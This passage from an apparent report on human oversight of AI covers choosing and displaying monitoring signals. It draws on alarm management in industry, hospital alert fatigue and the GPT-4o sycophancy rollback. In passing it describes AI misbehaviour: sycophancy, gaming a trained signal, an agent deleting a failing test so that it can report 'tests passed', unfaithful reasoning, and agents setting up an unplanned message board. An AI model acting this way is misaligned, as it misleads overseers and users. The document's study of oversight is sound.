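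Signal B becomes useful alongside signal A, because the absence of a flag from B can show that a flag from A is probably false. Two signals like B are each worthless alone but save €4.10 together. A company that tested its signals one at a time would discard both. Testing every combination is impractical, since 20 candidate signals form more than a million sets, but a company can at least test signals in pairs before discarding any.

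The last row shows how including every signal can make monitoring worse. If A and B feed one alarm, only 3.9 per cent of alarms point to a fault and the best response is to ignore them all, so adding B removes all the value of A.

These results depend on the cost of the response. Whatever the numbers, a single signal can be worth something only if:

P(fault | no flag) < cost of response / loss averted < P(fault | flag)

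Signal A meets this condition if a pause costs between about €2 and €139, so the company doesn't need a precise estimate of that cost. Signal B meets it only up to about €39. If the company found a quicker, equally effective check that cost €30, B alone would save about €1.80 per batch. Overseers can thus make a weak signal valuable by finding a cheaper response to it.

The calculation also assumes that overseers always act on a flag when they should. According to *Control systems*, by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, engineers typically assume that an industrial operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly one time in ten. Exceptional care can reduce this to one in 100 at best. If overseers ignored one flag in ten at random, signal A would save about €4.60 per batch instead of €5.10.

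No such calculation is possible for an unforeseen fault, because its probability and consequences are unknown. This is a good reason to keep the raw records where experts can search them, but a much weaker reason to put them all on the screen. The decision rule seems best for choosing which signals should interrupt an overseer or be shown routinely, with the remaining records available on request.

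### Alarm floods in the process industries

Refineries and chemical plants faced the same choice decades earlier. Once alarms were implemented in software, engineers could add one at almost no cost. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, explains in *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods* that an alarm is often an afterthought, added when someone realises that part of the process could go badly wrong. Each addition can be sensible while the total becomes unmanageable, because the engineer who adds an alarm thinks about the accident it might prevent, not the attention it takes from other alarms.

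On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, followed several hours of disturbances that began with an electrical storm. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the excessive number of alarms as one reason the response was less effective. Better alarm selection alone might not have prevented the accident. A valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, the control panel gave no overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

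The industry's main guides are now EEMUA's publication 191, *Alarm Systems* (fourth edition, 2024), and the American standard ISA-18.2, with its international counterpart IEC 62682. Their central rule is that an alarm must require a response. Slides by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE, 2021) therefore say that ordinary events such as "pump stopped" should not be alarms. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that every alarm needs a defined response and must go off early enough for the operator to carry it out before the situation escalates.

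The guides also limit how many alarms an operator should receive. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) gives a target of about one alarm per ten minutes in normal operation, because an operator needs about ten minutes to evaluate the situation, correct it and see the process recover. An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five arrive in ten minutes. A plant should be in an alarm flood less than 1 per cent of the time.

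Plants have often far exceeded these limits. The table shows EEMUA's recommendations and the range of actual averages across four groups of industries. Both come from *Alarm handling*, HPOG's briefing note for the oil and gas industry.

| Measure | Recommended | Actual averages |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | 144 | 900 to 2,000 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 180 to 350 |
| Alarms standing at one time | 9 | 35 to 100 |
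| Share of alarms with low, medium and high priority | 80, 15 and 5% | 25, 40 and 35% |

In the worst cases, alarm rates are far higher. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account in which Esso investigators counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift, about 12 a minute.

Average alarm rates can also give false reassurance, because most plant alarm systems fail during an upset, when operators need them most. The equivalent for an AI system might be a faulty software update that sets off hundreds of flags at once. One alarm about the update would be more useful to an overseer, but Naveed and colleagues list merging alerts from a single failure as another open problem.

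The chatbot monitor discussed earlier raises about 1,045 flags a day, more than seven times the recommended load for one operator. This is a loose comparison. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that its targets suit large plants with central control rooms, and an overseer who reads a chatbot's answer doesn't have to wait for a chemical process to recover. But basing the load on the time an operator has also works well for chatbots. If a flag takes three minutes and an overseer can spend four hours a day on flags, they can handle 80 a day, and the company should set its criterion or its staffing accordingly.

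The rule about responses is harder to apply to AI, because overseers often have no defined response beyond "look into it". HSE's principles allow an alarm to call for either assessment or action, and almost any oddity might deserve assessment. A company can narrow this down by writing down what the assessment involves and which findings would lead to action. For example, an alert about drift in the message classifier might require employees to check 200 recent messages and take the classifier out of service if more than ten went to the wrong department. If nobody can name a finding that would lead to action, the signal probably belongs in a report rather than an alert.

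Plants with too many alarms go through a review called rationalisation, in which a team of operators and engineers decides whether to keep each one. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests that many existing plants can start with the few alarms that repeat often and needlessly. The team can also replay the past month or year of alarms to estimate the effect of its proposed changes. An organisation could replay an AI monitor's past flags in the same way, and check whether any flag it plans to remove was the first sign of a real incident.

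### Alert overload in hospitals

Hospitals provide some of the best measurements of alert overload. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew and colleagues, 2014) reports a total of more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive-care patients. Most were silent, but nurses heard 187 alarms per bed per day. The researchers examined 12,671 alarms for irregular heart rhythms and judged 89 per cent of them false.

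More alerts also seem to reduce the attention each one gets. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that doctors and nurses became about 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. The study was observational, and patients who prompt many reminders may have complicated conditions that the standard advice fits less well. If the extra reminders caused even part of the drop, adding a new alert makes the existing ones less useful.

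A correct alert can be of little use if clinicians are already treating the patient. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested a sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save the patient. The model raised alerts in 18 per cent of the stays but missed 67 per cent of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis to whom clinicians had not given antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

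Most of the model's correct alerts therefore concerned patients whom clinicians were already treating. For the decision about antibiotics, these alerts were like the copy of signal A. About 840 alerts were correct, but at most 183 could have led to earlier treatment, so a hospital that judged the model only by its number of correct alerts would overestimate the model's value by a factor of more than four. The data come from 2018 and 2019, so they do not describe later versions of the model.

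### Deriving signals from hazards

Engineers can choose signals by starting from the data a system already records or from the harm they want to prevent. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends the second approach for new plants, where engineers should use hazard reviews and safety studies to establish which alarms are needed. In one common type of review, a team goes through the design part by part and asks how each part could depart from its intended behaviour, what would happen if it did, and what would prevent or reveal it.

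Applied to the hiring system, a hazard analysis might produce the following.

| How harm could arise | Signal that could reveal it | Response | Latest useful time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor audio ruins a transcript and lowers the score | Estimated transcription error rate | A manager listens to the recording | Before the rejection letter |
| Scores put non-native speakers at a disadvantage | Gap in scores between comparable groups | Technicians suspend the module, and people reassess the rejected applicants | Before the company deletes the recordings |
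| Scores stop predicting performance | Job ratings of people hired earlier | The company retrains or withdraws the module | Before the next round of hiring |
| The module rejects people who would have done well | None | None until a signal exists | |

The last row shows the main advantage of this approach. A team that began with the available logs would miss this signal, because no log contains it. Once the team knows about the gap, it can create a signal, for instance by having people assess a random sample of low-scoring applicants without seeing the scores. The analysis also exposes dashboard charts that correspond to no row in the table, and someone should explain why those charts are there.

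The time limits matter as much as the signals because, as Gaube and colleagues point out, a late signal restricts what an overseer can still do.

Hazard analysis takes expert time, and it finds only hazards that someone on the team can imagine. Before July 2026, few teams would have listed the possibility that agents in separate tests would set up a message board. As future work, Naveed and colleagues suggest software that would propose an initial set of monitors from a description of the system, its setting and the consequences of failure, and link each monitor to the requirement behind it. Domain experts would still approve the monitors.

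### The pull of whatever is easy to measure

Organisations that skip the hazard analysis tend to monitor what their software already counts. Researchers call this the streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Naveed and colleagues' findings fit this pattern. The properties their sources monitored most often included response times and similar operational measures, as well as drift in inputs and predictions. Only two sources monitored concept drift, the fewest for any property, although it can make a model wrong while everything else looks normal.

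This count of sources slightly exaggerates the neglect of concept drift. Many of the sources measure predictive performance, and doing so against fresh labels also catches harmful concept drift. But organisations often lack these labels, so they are likely to rely mostly on measures that don't need them.

A signal can also get worse because people rely on it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This can happen in at least two ways, selection and gaming. As an example of selection, a developer might try 100 versions of a chatbot and keep the one with the highest user ratings. If differences in ratings come half from quality and half from chance, on average only half of the winner's lead reflects quality. Gaming can occur when managers judge a support chatbot by how few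 customers ask for a human, because its designers can improve the figure by hiding the button that connects customers to one.

Training a model to score well on a signal can have the same effect as gaming, even if nobody intends it. The model will learn whatever raises its score, including behaviour that the signal wrongly rewards. Developers therefore have reason to keep some signals out of training and use them only for oversight.

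### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains which signals the company had before the release and how it weighed them.

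Before OpenAI released the update, its offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, looked generally good. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process included no evaluation for it. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update on the testers' impressions alone, and released it because of the users' response.

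A good test result is evidence against a fault only if a faulty model is less likely than a sound one to achieve it. OpenAI's offline evaluations were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy, so passing them revealed little about it. A good result in the A/B test may even have been evidence of sycophancy, because people can prefer answers that agree with them. If a sycophantic model had a 90 per cent chance of doing well in such a test and a sound one had a 60 per cent chance, a good result would multiply the odds of sycophancy by 1.5.

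The test also partly reused a training signal. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and OpenAI's A/B tests use the same kind of ratings, so training had pushed the model towards answers that would do well in the test. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

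It is less clear that the testers' unease justified cancelling the release. OpenAI does not report how often its testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine, so outsiders cannot calculate the equivalent of a false-alarm rate. If testers nearly always have some doubts, stopping for every doubt would stop nearly every release. But a short delay does far less harm than a bad update to a product with hundreds of millions of users. If the update would do 20 times as much harm as the delay, a 5 per cent chance of that harm would be enough to justify waiting. OpenAI could also have taken a smaller step, as in the example of signal B, by asking the testers what felt wrong and building a quick test for it.

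Signals from the full release were much clearer. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April and watched early use and user feedback for two days. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving acceptably. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. The company has since promised to add sycophancy evaluations and to block releases over behavioural problems based on indirect measures or testers' judgements, even when A/B tests look good. This account comes from OpenAI's own early assessment, which gives no figures for any of the tests.

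### Checking that a signal works

Choosing which signals to show requires assumptions about their hit rates, their false-alarm rates and how overseers respond to them. An organisation can test these assumptions in three ways, each of which compensates for a weakness in the others.

A proxy is a signal that stands in for something harder to observe, such as a language model's rating of an answer in place of the customer's satisfaction. A monitoring system can check proxies by comparing them with outcomes. Naveed and colleagues recommend linking a sample of flagged and unflagged cases to expert reviews, incident reports or late labels as these become available. The results show when the proxy is reliable and which failures it misses. If outcomes never become available, they suggest comparing several measures with one another. This is weaker evidence, because measures that miss the same failures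 will still agree.

An organisation can also test its monitoring by planting known faults. Airports do this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags to see whether screeners notice. In the shop with the outdated order records, engineers could deliberately delay the records in a test copy of the system. They would learn whether any alarm goes off, how long it takes, and whether it leads people to the late records or only to the resulting complaints. If a monitor catches 80 of 100 planted faults, its hit rate for faults of that kind is probably between 71 and 87 per cent, though real faults may be harder to catch.

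An organisation can find the faults its monitor misses by checking unflagged cases, but it has to check a lot of them. With signal A, about 0.2 per cent of unflagged batches are faulty, so a random check of 1,000 would find around two. From two faults, the company could conclude only that the signal's hit rate is between about 54 and 97 per cent. The chatbot's missed faults are much rarer, so the same check would most likely find none.

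Naveed and colleagues propose concentrating on uncertain cases, high-risk decisions and cases where monitors disagree. Suppose a second score could pick out the 10% of unflagged batches that contain half of the missed faults. Checking 1,000 of those batches would find about 11 faults, compared with about two if the 1,000 were chosen at random from all unflagged batches. The company should still check some of the other batches at random, or it will never discover faults that none of its monitors detects.

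These tests also help decide when to remove a signal. An alarm that goes off daily and never changes a decision is a good candidate. One that hasn't gone off in years may be useless or may guard against a rare disaster, and you can't tell which from its history alone. Deliberately introducing the fault it is meant to detect can at least show whether it still works.

Published evidence rarely includes tests of this kind. Naveed and colleagues found that 45 of the 78 sources with an approach or tool report no formal evaluation, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production. Of those 45, 42 come from outside academic publishing, and most of these are the websites of monitoring tools. The existing evaluations mainly measure technical performance, such as accuracy and speed, and seldom examine how the monitor affects its users. One vendor claims 20 to 30 per cent faster resolution of incidents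 but reports no formal evaluation. Buyers who want to know what such a tool misses will have to plant the faults and sample the unflagged cases themselves.

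## Representing signals to overseers

An organisation that has chosen a signal must separately choose its representation, the form in which it reaches an overseer. Overseers learn nothing from a good signal shown as a number they cannot interpret, or from a signal that carries no information, however it is displayed.

### One flag in seven forms

The chatbot monitor described earlier flags about 1,045 of 100,000 answers a day, and 45 of those flags are correct. When it flags an answer about a child's medicine, the company could pass the flag on in at least seven forms.

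| Form | What reaches the overseer | What the overseer can see | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | "0.91" | Which answers rank above others | How often such a score is right |
| Probability | "4% chance of a fault" | Whether a check is worth its cost | How much evidence lies behind the estimate |
| Frequency | "4 of 100 such flags are right" | The same, and which cases were counted | Whether this case is typical of them |
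| Category | "Check today" | What to do | How close the case was to the boundary |
| Trend with control limits | Today's flags beside the normal range | Whether something has changed | Every single case |
| Generated summary | "Gives a dose without asking the child's weight" | A possible reason for concern | Whatever the model left out |
| Full record | The whole conversation | Everything the system logged | Patterns across conversations |

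A category is enough if the overseer has only one decision to make. In the supplier payments example, pausing a batch is worth the cost when the probability of a fault is above 5 per cent, so labelling each batch "pause" or "let go" would lead to the same decisions as giving the exact probability. But if a busy day doubles the cost of a check to €100, the company should pause only batches above 10 per cent, and the overseer can't tell from the labels which batches those are.

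A trend chart can hide a serious change if it tracks the wrong quantity. Control limits mark the range of normal variation, usually three standard deviations on either side of the average. For the chatbot's daily flags, the limits are about 950 and 1,140. If the number of faulty answers doubles from 50 to 100 a day, expected flags rise only to 1,089, well within the limits. A chart of confirmed faults would work better. If overseers read a random tenth of the flags, they normally confirm about 32 faults a week. After the doubling they would confirm about 63, far above that chart's upper limit of 48.

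### Frequencies and dotplots

In experiments, people have solved more probability problems correctly when given counts instead of percentages. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 people problems such as working out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. Some versions gave the base rate, hit rate and false-alarm rate as percentages. Others gave them as natural frequencies, which are counts from a single population, such as "8 of every 10 women with cancer". Participants reasoned correctly in 16 per cent of cases with percentages and 46 per cent with frequencies. A meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs (2017) also found that people did better with frequencies, but success rates were lower, at about 4 and 24 per cent.

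For the chatbot, the natural-frequency version is: "Of 100,000 answers, 50 are faulty, and the monitor flags 45 of them. It also flags about 1,000 answers that aren't faulty." This shows an overseer that most flags are false. But about three-quarters of the people in the meta-analysis got the answer wrong even when given frequencies. If the software can calculate that about 4 in 100 flags are right, the display should include that figure so that overseers don't have to work it out.

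A frequency also depends on which cases someone counts. Suppose a tenth of the flags concern medicines, and 25 in 100 of those are right, compared with 2 in 100 of the rest. The overall figure is still about 4 in 100, which badly understates the risk in the answer about a child's dose. Narrower groups give more relevant figures but contain fewer past cases, so the estimates are less certain.

Quantile dotplots use frequencies to show a whole range of possible values. They divide a probability distribution into, say, 20 dots that each represent a 5 per cent chance, so the viewer counts dots instead of judging areas under a curve. For example, employees check 200 messages that a classifier has sorted and find six errors. The observed error rate is 3 per cent, but the true rate could easily be higher or lower. If all error rates were equally plausible beforehand, about 18 of the 20 dots would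 lie above 2 per cent and two above 5 per cent. An overseer whose rule is to retrain the classifier at 5 per cent can see that the true rate might be that high but probably isn't.

In *When (ish) is My Bus?* (2016), Kay, Kola, Hullman and Munson found that people's probability estimates varied less with quantile dotplots than with density curves. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (2018), Fernandes and colleagues tested people's decisions about when to leave for a bus, with rewards that depended on their choices. Participants who saw 50-dot plots earned 97 per cent of the best possible expected payoff, five percentage points more than those who saw no uncertainty information, and their decisions were more consistent. Catching a bus is a small, familiar decision, though, and passengers soon find out whether they chose well, while overseers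 of rare faults may have to wait months for such feedback.

### Graded alarms

A likelihood alarm has several levels that indicate how probable a fault is, whereas an ordinary alarm is either on or off. Suppose the chatbot company keeps its threshold but marks the highest-scoring flags "likely". With the same monitor and a d′ of 3.6, the flags could divide as follows:

| Level | Flags a day | Right | Share right | Reading time at three minutes each |
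|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 56 | 28 | 50% | 3 hours |
| Possible | 989 | 17 | 1.7% | 49 hours |

The monitor still catches the same 45 faults, but one overseer could find 28 of them in a morning by reading all 56 "likely" flags. Reading 56 plain flags in random order would uncover two or three. However, a busy overseer may stop reading the "possible" flags altogether and miss the other 17 faults.

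In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz had participants perform a tracking task while monitoring a set of numbers for a signal. An automated aid indicated how likely a signal was, using colours or synthetic speech. These likelihood alarms could improve how people divided their attention without necessarily adding to their load. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014), Wiczorek and Manzey compared likelihood alarms with yes-or-no alarms, also in a laboratory with two tasks. People trusted the likelihood alarms more, complied with them more often and performed better on both tasks.

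Wiczorek and Manzey also let some participants check an alarm against the raw data. This improved their responses to both yes-or-no and graded alarms, but their performance on the other task fell with yes-or-no alarms and not with graded ones. This suggests that grades help people decide when to open the underlying record. It is less clear how long the benefit lasts in a job where the lower grade is right once in 60 times.

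### Showing the AI's confidence

The AI system's own confidence is another graded signal, and many products already display it. Even a calibrated confidence score may not improve decisions.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict, with help from an AI model, whether a person's income was above $50,000. Showing participants the model's confidence helped them trust it more when it was more likely to be right, but didn't make the decisions they made with its help more accurate. Knowing that the model is unsure about a case improves accuracy only if the person knows something about that case that the model doesn't.

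A high confidence score may also discourage people from checking for themselves. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. Participants also gave the predictions too little weight overall, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information. The two findings are compatible, since a person can put in less effort and still trust their own judgment too much.

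The drop in an overseer's effort matters most when the AI is confidently wrong. Suppose careful reading catches 60 per cent of faults and hurried reading catches 20 per cent. If the AI is highly confident in 10 of 50 faulty cases and the overseer hurries through those 10, the expected number of faults caught falls from 30 to 26. The time saved might justify this loss. But if the faults in the high-confidence cases are also the most harmful, the company could hide the AI's confidence until the overseer has made an initial judgement.

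### Ecological interface design

All of these forms represent a signal that someone chose in advance. Ecological interface design is meant to help operators deal with faults that no one foresaw. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set it out in *Ecological Interface Design: Theoretical Foundations* (1992), mainly for industrial plants. Operators can handle familiar events by habit and anticipated ones by following a procedure. When an event is neither familiar nor anticipated, they have to reason from how the plant works, so the interface should show the rules that govern the plant.

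For example, if 10 litres a second flow into a water tank, 8 flow out and the level stays the same, 2 litres a second are going somewhere else. A display that places the three figures together, perhaps as connected bars that should line up, lets an operator see the leak without an alarm specific to it. Three separate gauges give the same information, but the operator has to think of doing the subtraction.

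Designers use Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy, which describes the same system at five levels, to decide what to show. *Informing Design of a Command and Control Decision Support Interface* (2004) describes the links between levels as means and ends, and uses them to find where operators need to reason about the system. For anything in the hierarchy, the level above explains why it is there and the level below explains how it is achieved. The hiring system might look like this.

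| Level | Water-heating plant | Hiring system |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Deliver enough water at the right temperature | Invite people who would do the job well, and treat applicants fairly |
| Abstract function | Conservation of mass and energy | Accounting for every applicant, keeping relevant information, comparing like with like |
| Generalised function | Pumping, heating, storing | Recording, transcribing, scoring, inviting |
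| Physical function | State and capacity of each pump and valve | Versions and settings of each module, thresholds, servers |
| Physical form | Appearance and location of the equipment | The actual recordings, transcripts and log entries |

An overseer could use these levels to investigate a fall in invitations to non-native speakers, which is a problem of purpose. One level down, the overseer might find that information is being lost between the spoken answers and the scores. Further down, the overseer could trace the loss to transcription, then to a recent version of the transcription module, and finally to a single garbled transcript that shows the fault. Someone who started with that transcript would not see why the fault mattered.

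The analogy with a plant is weakest at the second level, which is where much of an industrial interface's usefulness comes from. The hiring system has some constraints as strict as the one on water. If 1,000 applications arrive, 940 receive scores and the deadline rule excludes 45, then 15 are missing. A display of these totals would reveal lost applications whatever the cause. No such constraint connects a transcript with the correct fit score, so the totals could balance even if every score was wrong.

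The hierarchy also doesn't extend to the inside of a learned model. Engineers gave each pump in a plant a function, but nobody assigned one to each number in a neural network, so a display can't show part by part how the model produces a score. An AI agent can also change its own structure by writing itself a new tool, while a plant's structure changes only when someone rebuilds it. For example, a diagram of OpenAI's test agents drawn beforehand would have omitted the message board that the agents set up in July 2026.

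Experiments on ecological interfaces have mostly used simulated plants. Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente (1996) had a handful of people run a simulated water system over six months. Those whose display included the system's higher-level functions performed more consistently than those who saw only the state of its components. Simkute and colleagues recommend ecological interface design for generative AI, but they base this on the older research. For the reasons above, those results can't simply be applied to AI.

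### Layered displays at Fermilab

Control rooms apply the idea of levels through layered displays. Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory in the United States, is modernising the control system for its accelerators. Its guide for interface developers, *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Digital Control System* (Hill, Polzin and colleagues, 2023), specifies two levels.

1. **Comfort displays.** Everyone in the control room can see these overview screens, which combine data on the equipment and the particle beam. They contain no controls. Operators should be able to tell at a glance that conditions are getting worse, and should get their first indication of trouble here.
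2. **Operator interfaces.** These contain the details and controls for particular tasks, such as finding which machine is degrading the beam and correcting it.

According to the guide's glossary, operators "chase a loss" when they adjust the equipment to improve the beam in one area and make it worse in another. The local display would show only the improvement, which is a good reason to keep the overview in sight. An AI company can do the same thing by retraining a transcription module on one accent and making it worse at others, and an engineer who monitored only the first accent would not see the harm.

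Some of the rules are about giving numbers context. Hill and colleagues show live data in a colour that stands out against its normal operating range in pale grey, so that operators don't have to remember the range. Each colour should have only one meaning. They also criticise an alphabetical index of programs, because operators look for programs by function and use some far more than others. These design requirements draw partly on interviews with operators, so they are evidence of what experienced staff find useful, not of how many faults staff catch.

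Overseers must be able to reach the lower level quickly. Simkute and colleagues describe a study of stock exchange traders whose job changed from making trades to monitoring automated ones. The traders couldn't follow the trades in real time, so they watched at a higher level of abstraction. Interpreting that information also took effort, and they missed more trades while doing it. Two levels may also be too few, or they may be the wrong levels. *Making Abstraction Concrete* (2026), a survey of abstraction in interactive systems, reports research in which even interfaces with several levels did not meet users' varied needs for information.

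### Plans, summaries and full traces of agents

Choosing a level is harder when monitoring AI agents because their records are so long. If a 5,000-word trace takes 20 minutes to read, reading 100 traces a day would take 33 hours. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) therefore argues that interfaces must summarise an agent's goals, current state, recent actions and pending decisions. Pending decisions are especially useful for real-time oversight because they are the only item on the list that an overseer can still prevent.

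A plan is a summary that the overseer sees before the agent acts. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying with a credit card. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much people took part in each stage. The agent worked well when the plan was good and people intervened where necessary during execution, but a plausible plan could easily lead people to misplace their trust. A plan also states only what the agent intends to do, so an overseer who approves it still needs to know whether the agent followed it.

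Full traces, by contrast, can be too long to search easily. For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson and colleagues (2025) interviewed five developers, who found it hard to locate errors in long conversations between agents. They then built a tool that gives a visual overview of the messages and lets users return to an earlier one, change it and run the agents again. In a study with 14 participants, these resets were important for finding what had gone wrong. However, the participants were debugging, and someone overseeing a live system usually can't undo a payment or a sent email.

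Grouping details and removing them seem to have different effects. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people used logical explanations to classify cases. Grouping related details significantly reduced their errors. Removing irrelevant details had no significant effect on accuracy, but people who saw explanations with both changes were faster than those who saw the original or the grouped version. Neither change significantly affected their confidence.

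In that experiment, a formal procedure established which details were irrelevant before removing them. A language model that shortens an agent's trace may remove relevant details, because relevance depends on a fault the model may not have detected. An organisation can therefore group details more freely than it deletes them. For example, the summary "The agent read 40 files, all in the project folder" saves nearly as much time as omitting the files, and the overseer would notice if one file came from somewhere else.

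Overseers also interpret a summary through their mental model of the agent. A note that an agent "retried the login" is reassuring if the overseer knows the agent stops after three attempts. People are often said to work better with AI teammates when they have such a model. In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, Narayanan and Feigh test this hypothesis with a hierarchical team of three.

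### Summaries that omit the fault

The most serious objection to generated summaries is that they can be wrong in the cases that matter. An overseer can learn to correct for a chart with a bad scale, because it distorts every value in the same way. But a summary can be accurate for weeks and then leave out one sentence, and the overseer can't tell from the remaining text that anything is missing.

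A summary of an agent's log can mislead overseers by dropping a qualification. "Tests passed", for example, means something else if the agent had deleted the failing test. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. Many of the summaries made broader claims than the research supported, and the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely to do so as summaries written by people. However, the models are now old, and scientific articles differ from agents' logs.

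An overseer can't assume that an agent's explanation contains the real reason for its action. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Later models may do better or worse. Explanations can also make people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it is correct, as *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found.

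The usual response to concerns about summaries is that overseers can open the underlying record. *ParallelPilot* (2026) presents a tool for supervising several coding agents at once and makes this access a design goal, which it calls "re-engagement". The tool condenses each agent's work into status cards and cues about what needs attention. The paper concludes that developers also need a clear path from that summary to the code, decisions and evidence behind it.

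People who can check a summary against its sources often don't. In *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025), the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults, who clicked on a link inside the AI summary in about 1 per cent of visits to pages that had a summary. Web users are not responsible for catching errors, so this figure may be a poor guide to how trained overseers behave. A closer comparison is *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), in which Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system. An aid diagnosed faults, and the students could check each diagnosis against the system's raw data, but they often checked too little of it. Students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked more, though still not always enough.

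People seem to over-rely on AI partly because checking its answers takes effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) report five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Participants over-relied on it less often when the explanation made its answer easy to verify, or when a correct answer earned them more money. This supports linking each sentence of a summary to the exact log entries behind it, rather than to the top of a 5,000-word trace.

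Links on claims can't reveal what a summary omits, however. Overseers therefore also have to open some records whose summaries report no fault, which is slow. Suppose 20 of 1,000 tasks are faulty and the summaries mention the fault in 16. Reading a random 5 per cent of the remaining 984 traces would take about 16 hours, for a one-in-five chance of finding at least one of the other four faults. It would be faster to have software extract certain facts directly from the log, such as every file deleted, payment made and outside address contacted, and print them beside the summary. Overseers would then see a deletion even if the model that wrote the summary had misunderstood it and left it out.

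### What overseers asked for

Most of this research tests people on a ready-made display, but the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* had overseers design their own. Four groups of experts in psychology or computer science took part in two sessions of two hours each. They first had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, working on paper with a sample solution and the points the AI had given. In the second session, each group designed a paper mock-up of its ideal interface.

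Many participants tried to check every answer, which left less than 15 seconds for each, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they concentrated on borderline grades or used what they had learned about the AI's weaknesses to look for points it had wrongly awarded. Both strategies depend on how the grades are represented. For example, sorting the tests by distance from the pass mark instead of alphabetically puts the borderline cases at the top.

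The researchers identified four requirements from participants, who wanted to understand their own tasks and responsibilities, to understand the AI's abilities and how it reached its decisions, to contribute something meaningful, and to exchange views with other overseers and the AI. The researchers used a theory of what makes work satisfying to develop these into 12 design considerations. They argue that a bored overseer will miss things even with a perfect display. The groups were small and their designs were not built, so it remains to be tested whether such interfaces help people find more errors.

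The wish to contribute also suggests that a display should show what the overseer can do about a signal. Herrmann (2025), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that an interface for intervention should let people look selectively at an automated process, present the possible steps and make them easy to reverse. In his example, an AI system warns that a pump needs replacing. A plant operator who doubts the warning could raise the threshold for pressure fluctuations, then check whether past warnings that proved correct would still have appeared. The operator would learn what the threshold means, which the warning alone could not show.

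## Matching signals to the task, the risk and the overseer's role

The signals an overseer should see depend on the powers and time that come with the role. If AI software misses a bleed in a patient's brain scan, the doctor reading the scan needs to know within minutes, while the software's developer needs a few dozen such cases before it can look for a common cause. The choice of signals also depends on which part of the task layer the overseer watches and on the risk profile.

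### Signals from the four parts of the task layer

One of Gaube and colleagues' cases is a hospital where AI software looks for haemorrhages, or bleeds, in head CT scans. Each part of this task layer produces different signals.

- **Task outcome.** Did the hospital find the patients with bleeds and treat them in time? This signal is closest to the harm, but it can arrive days late.
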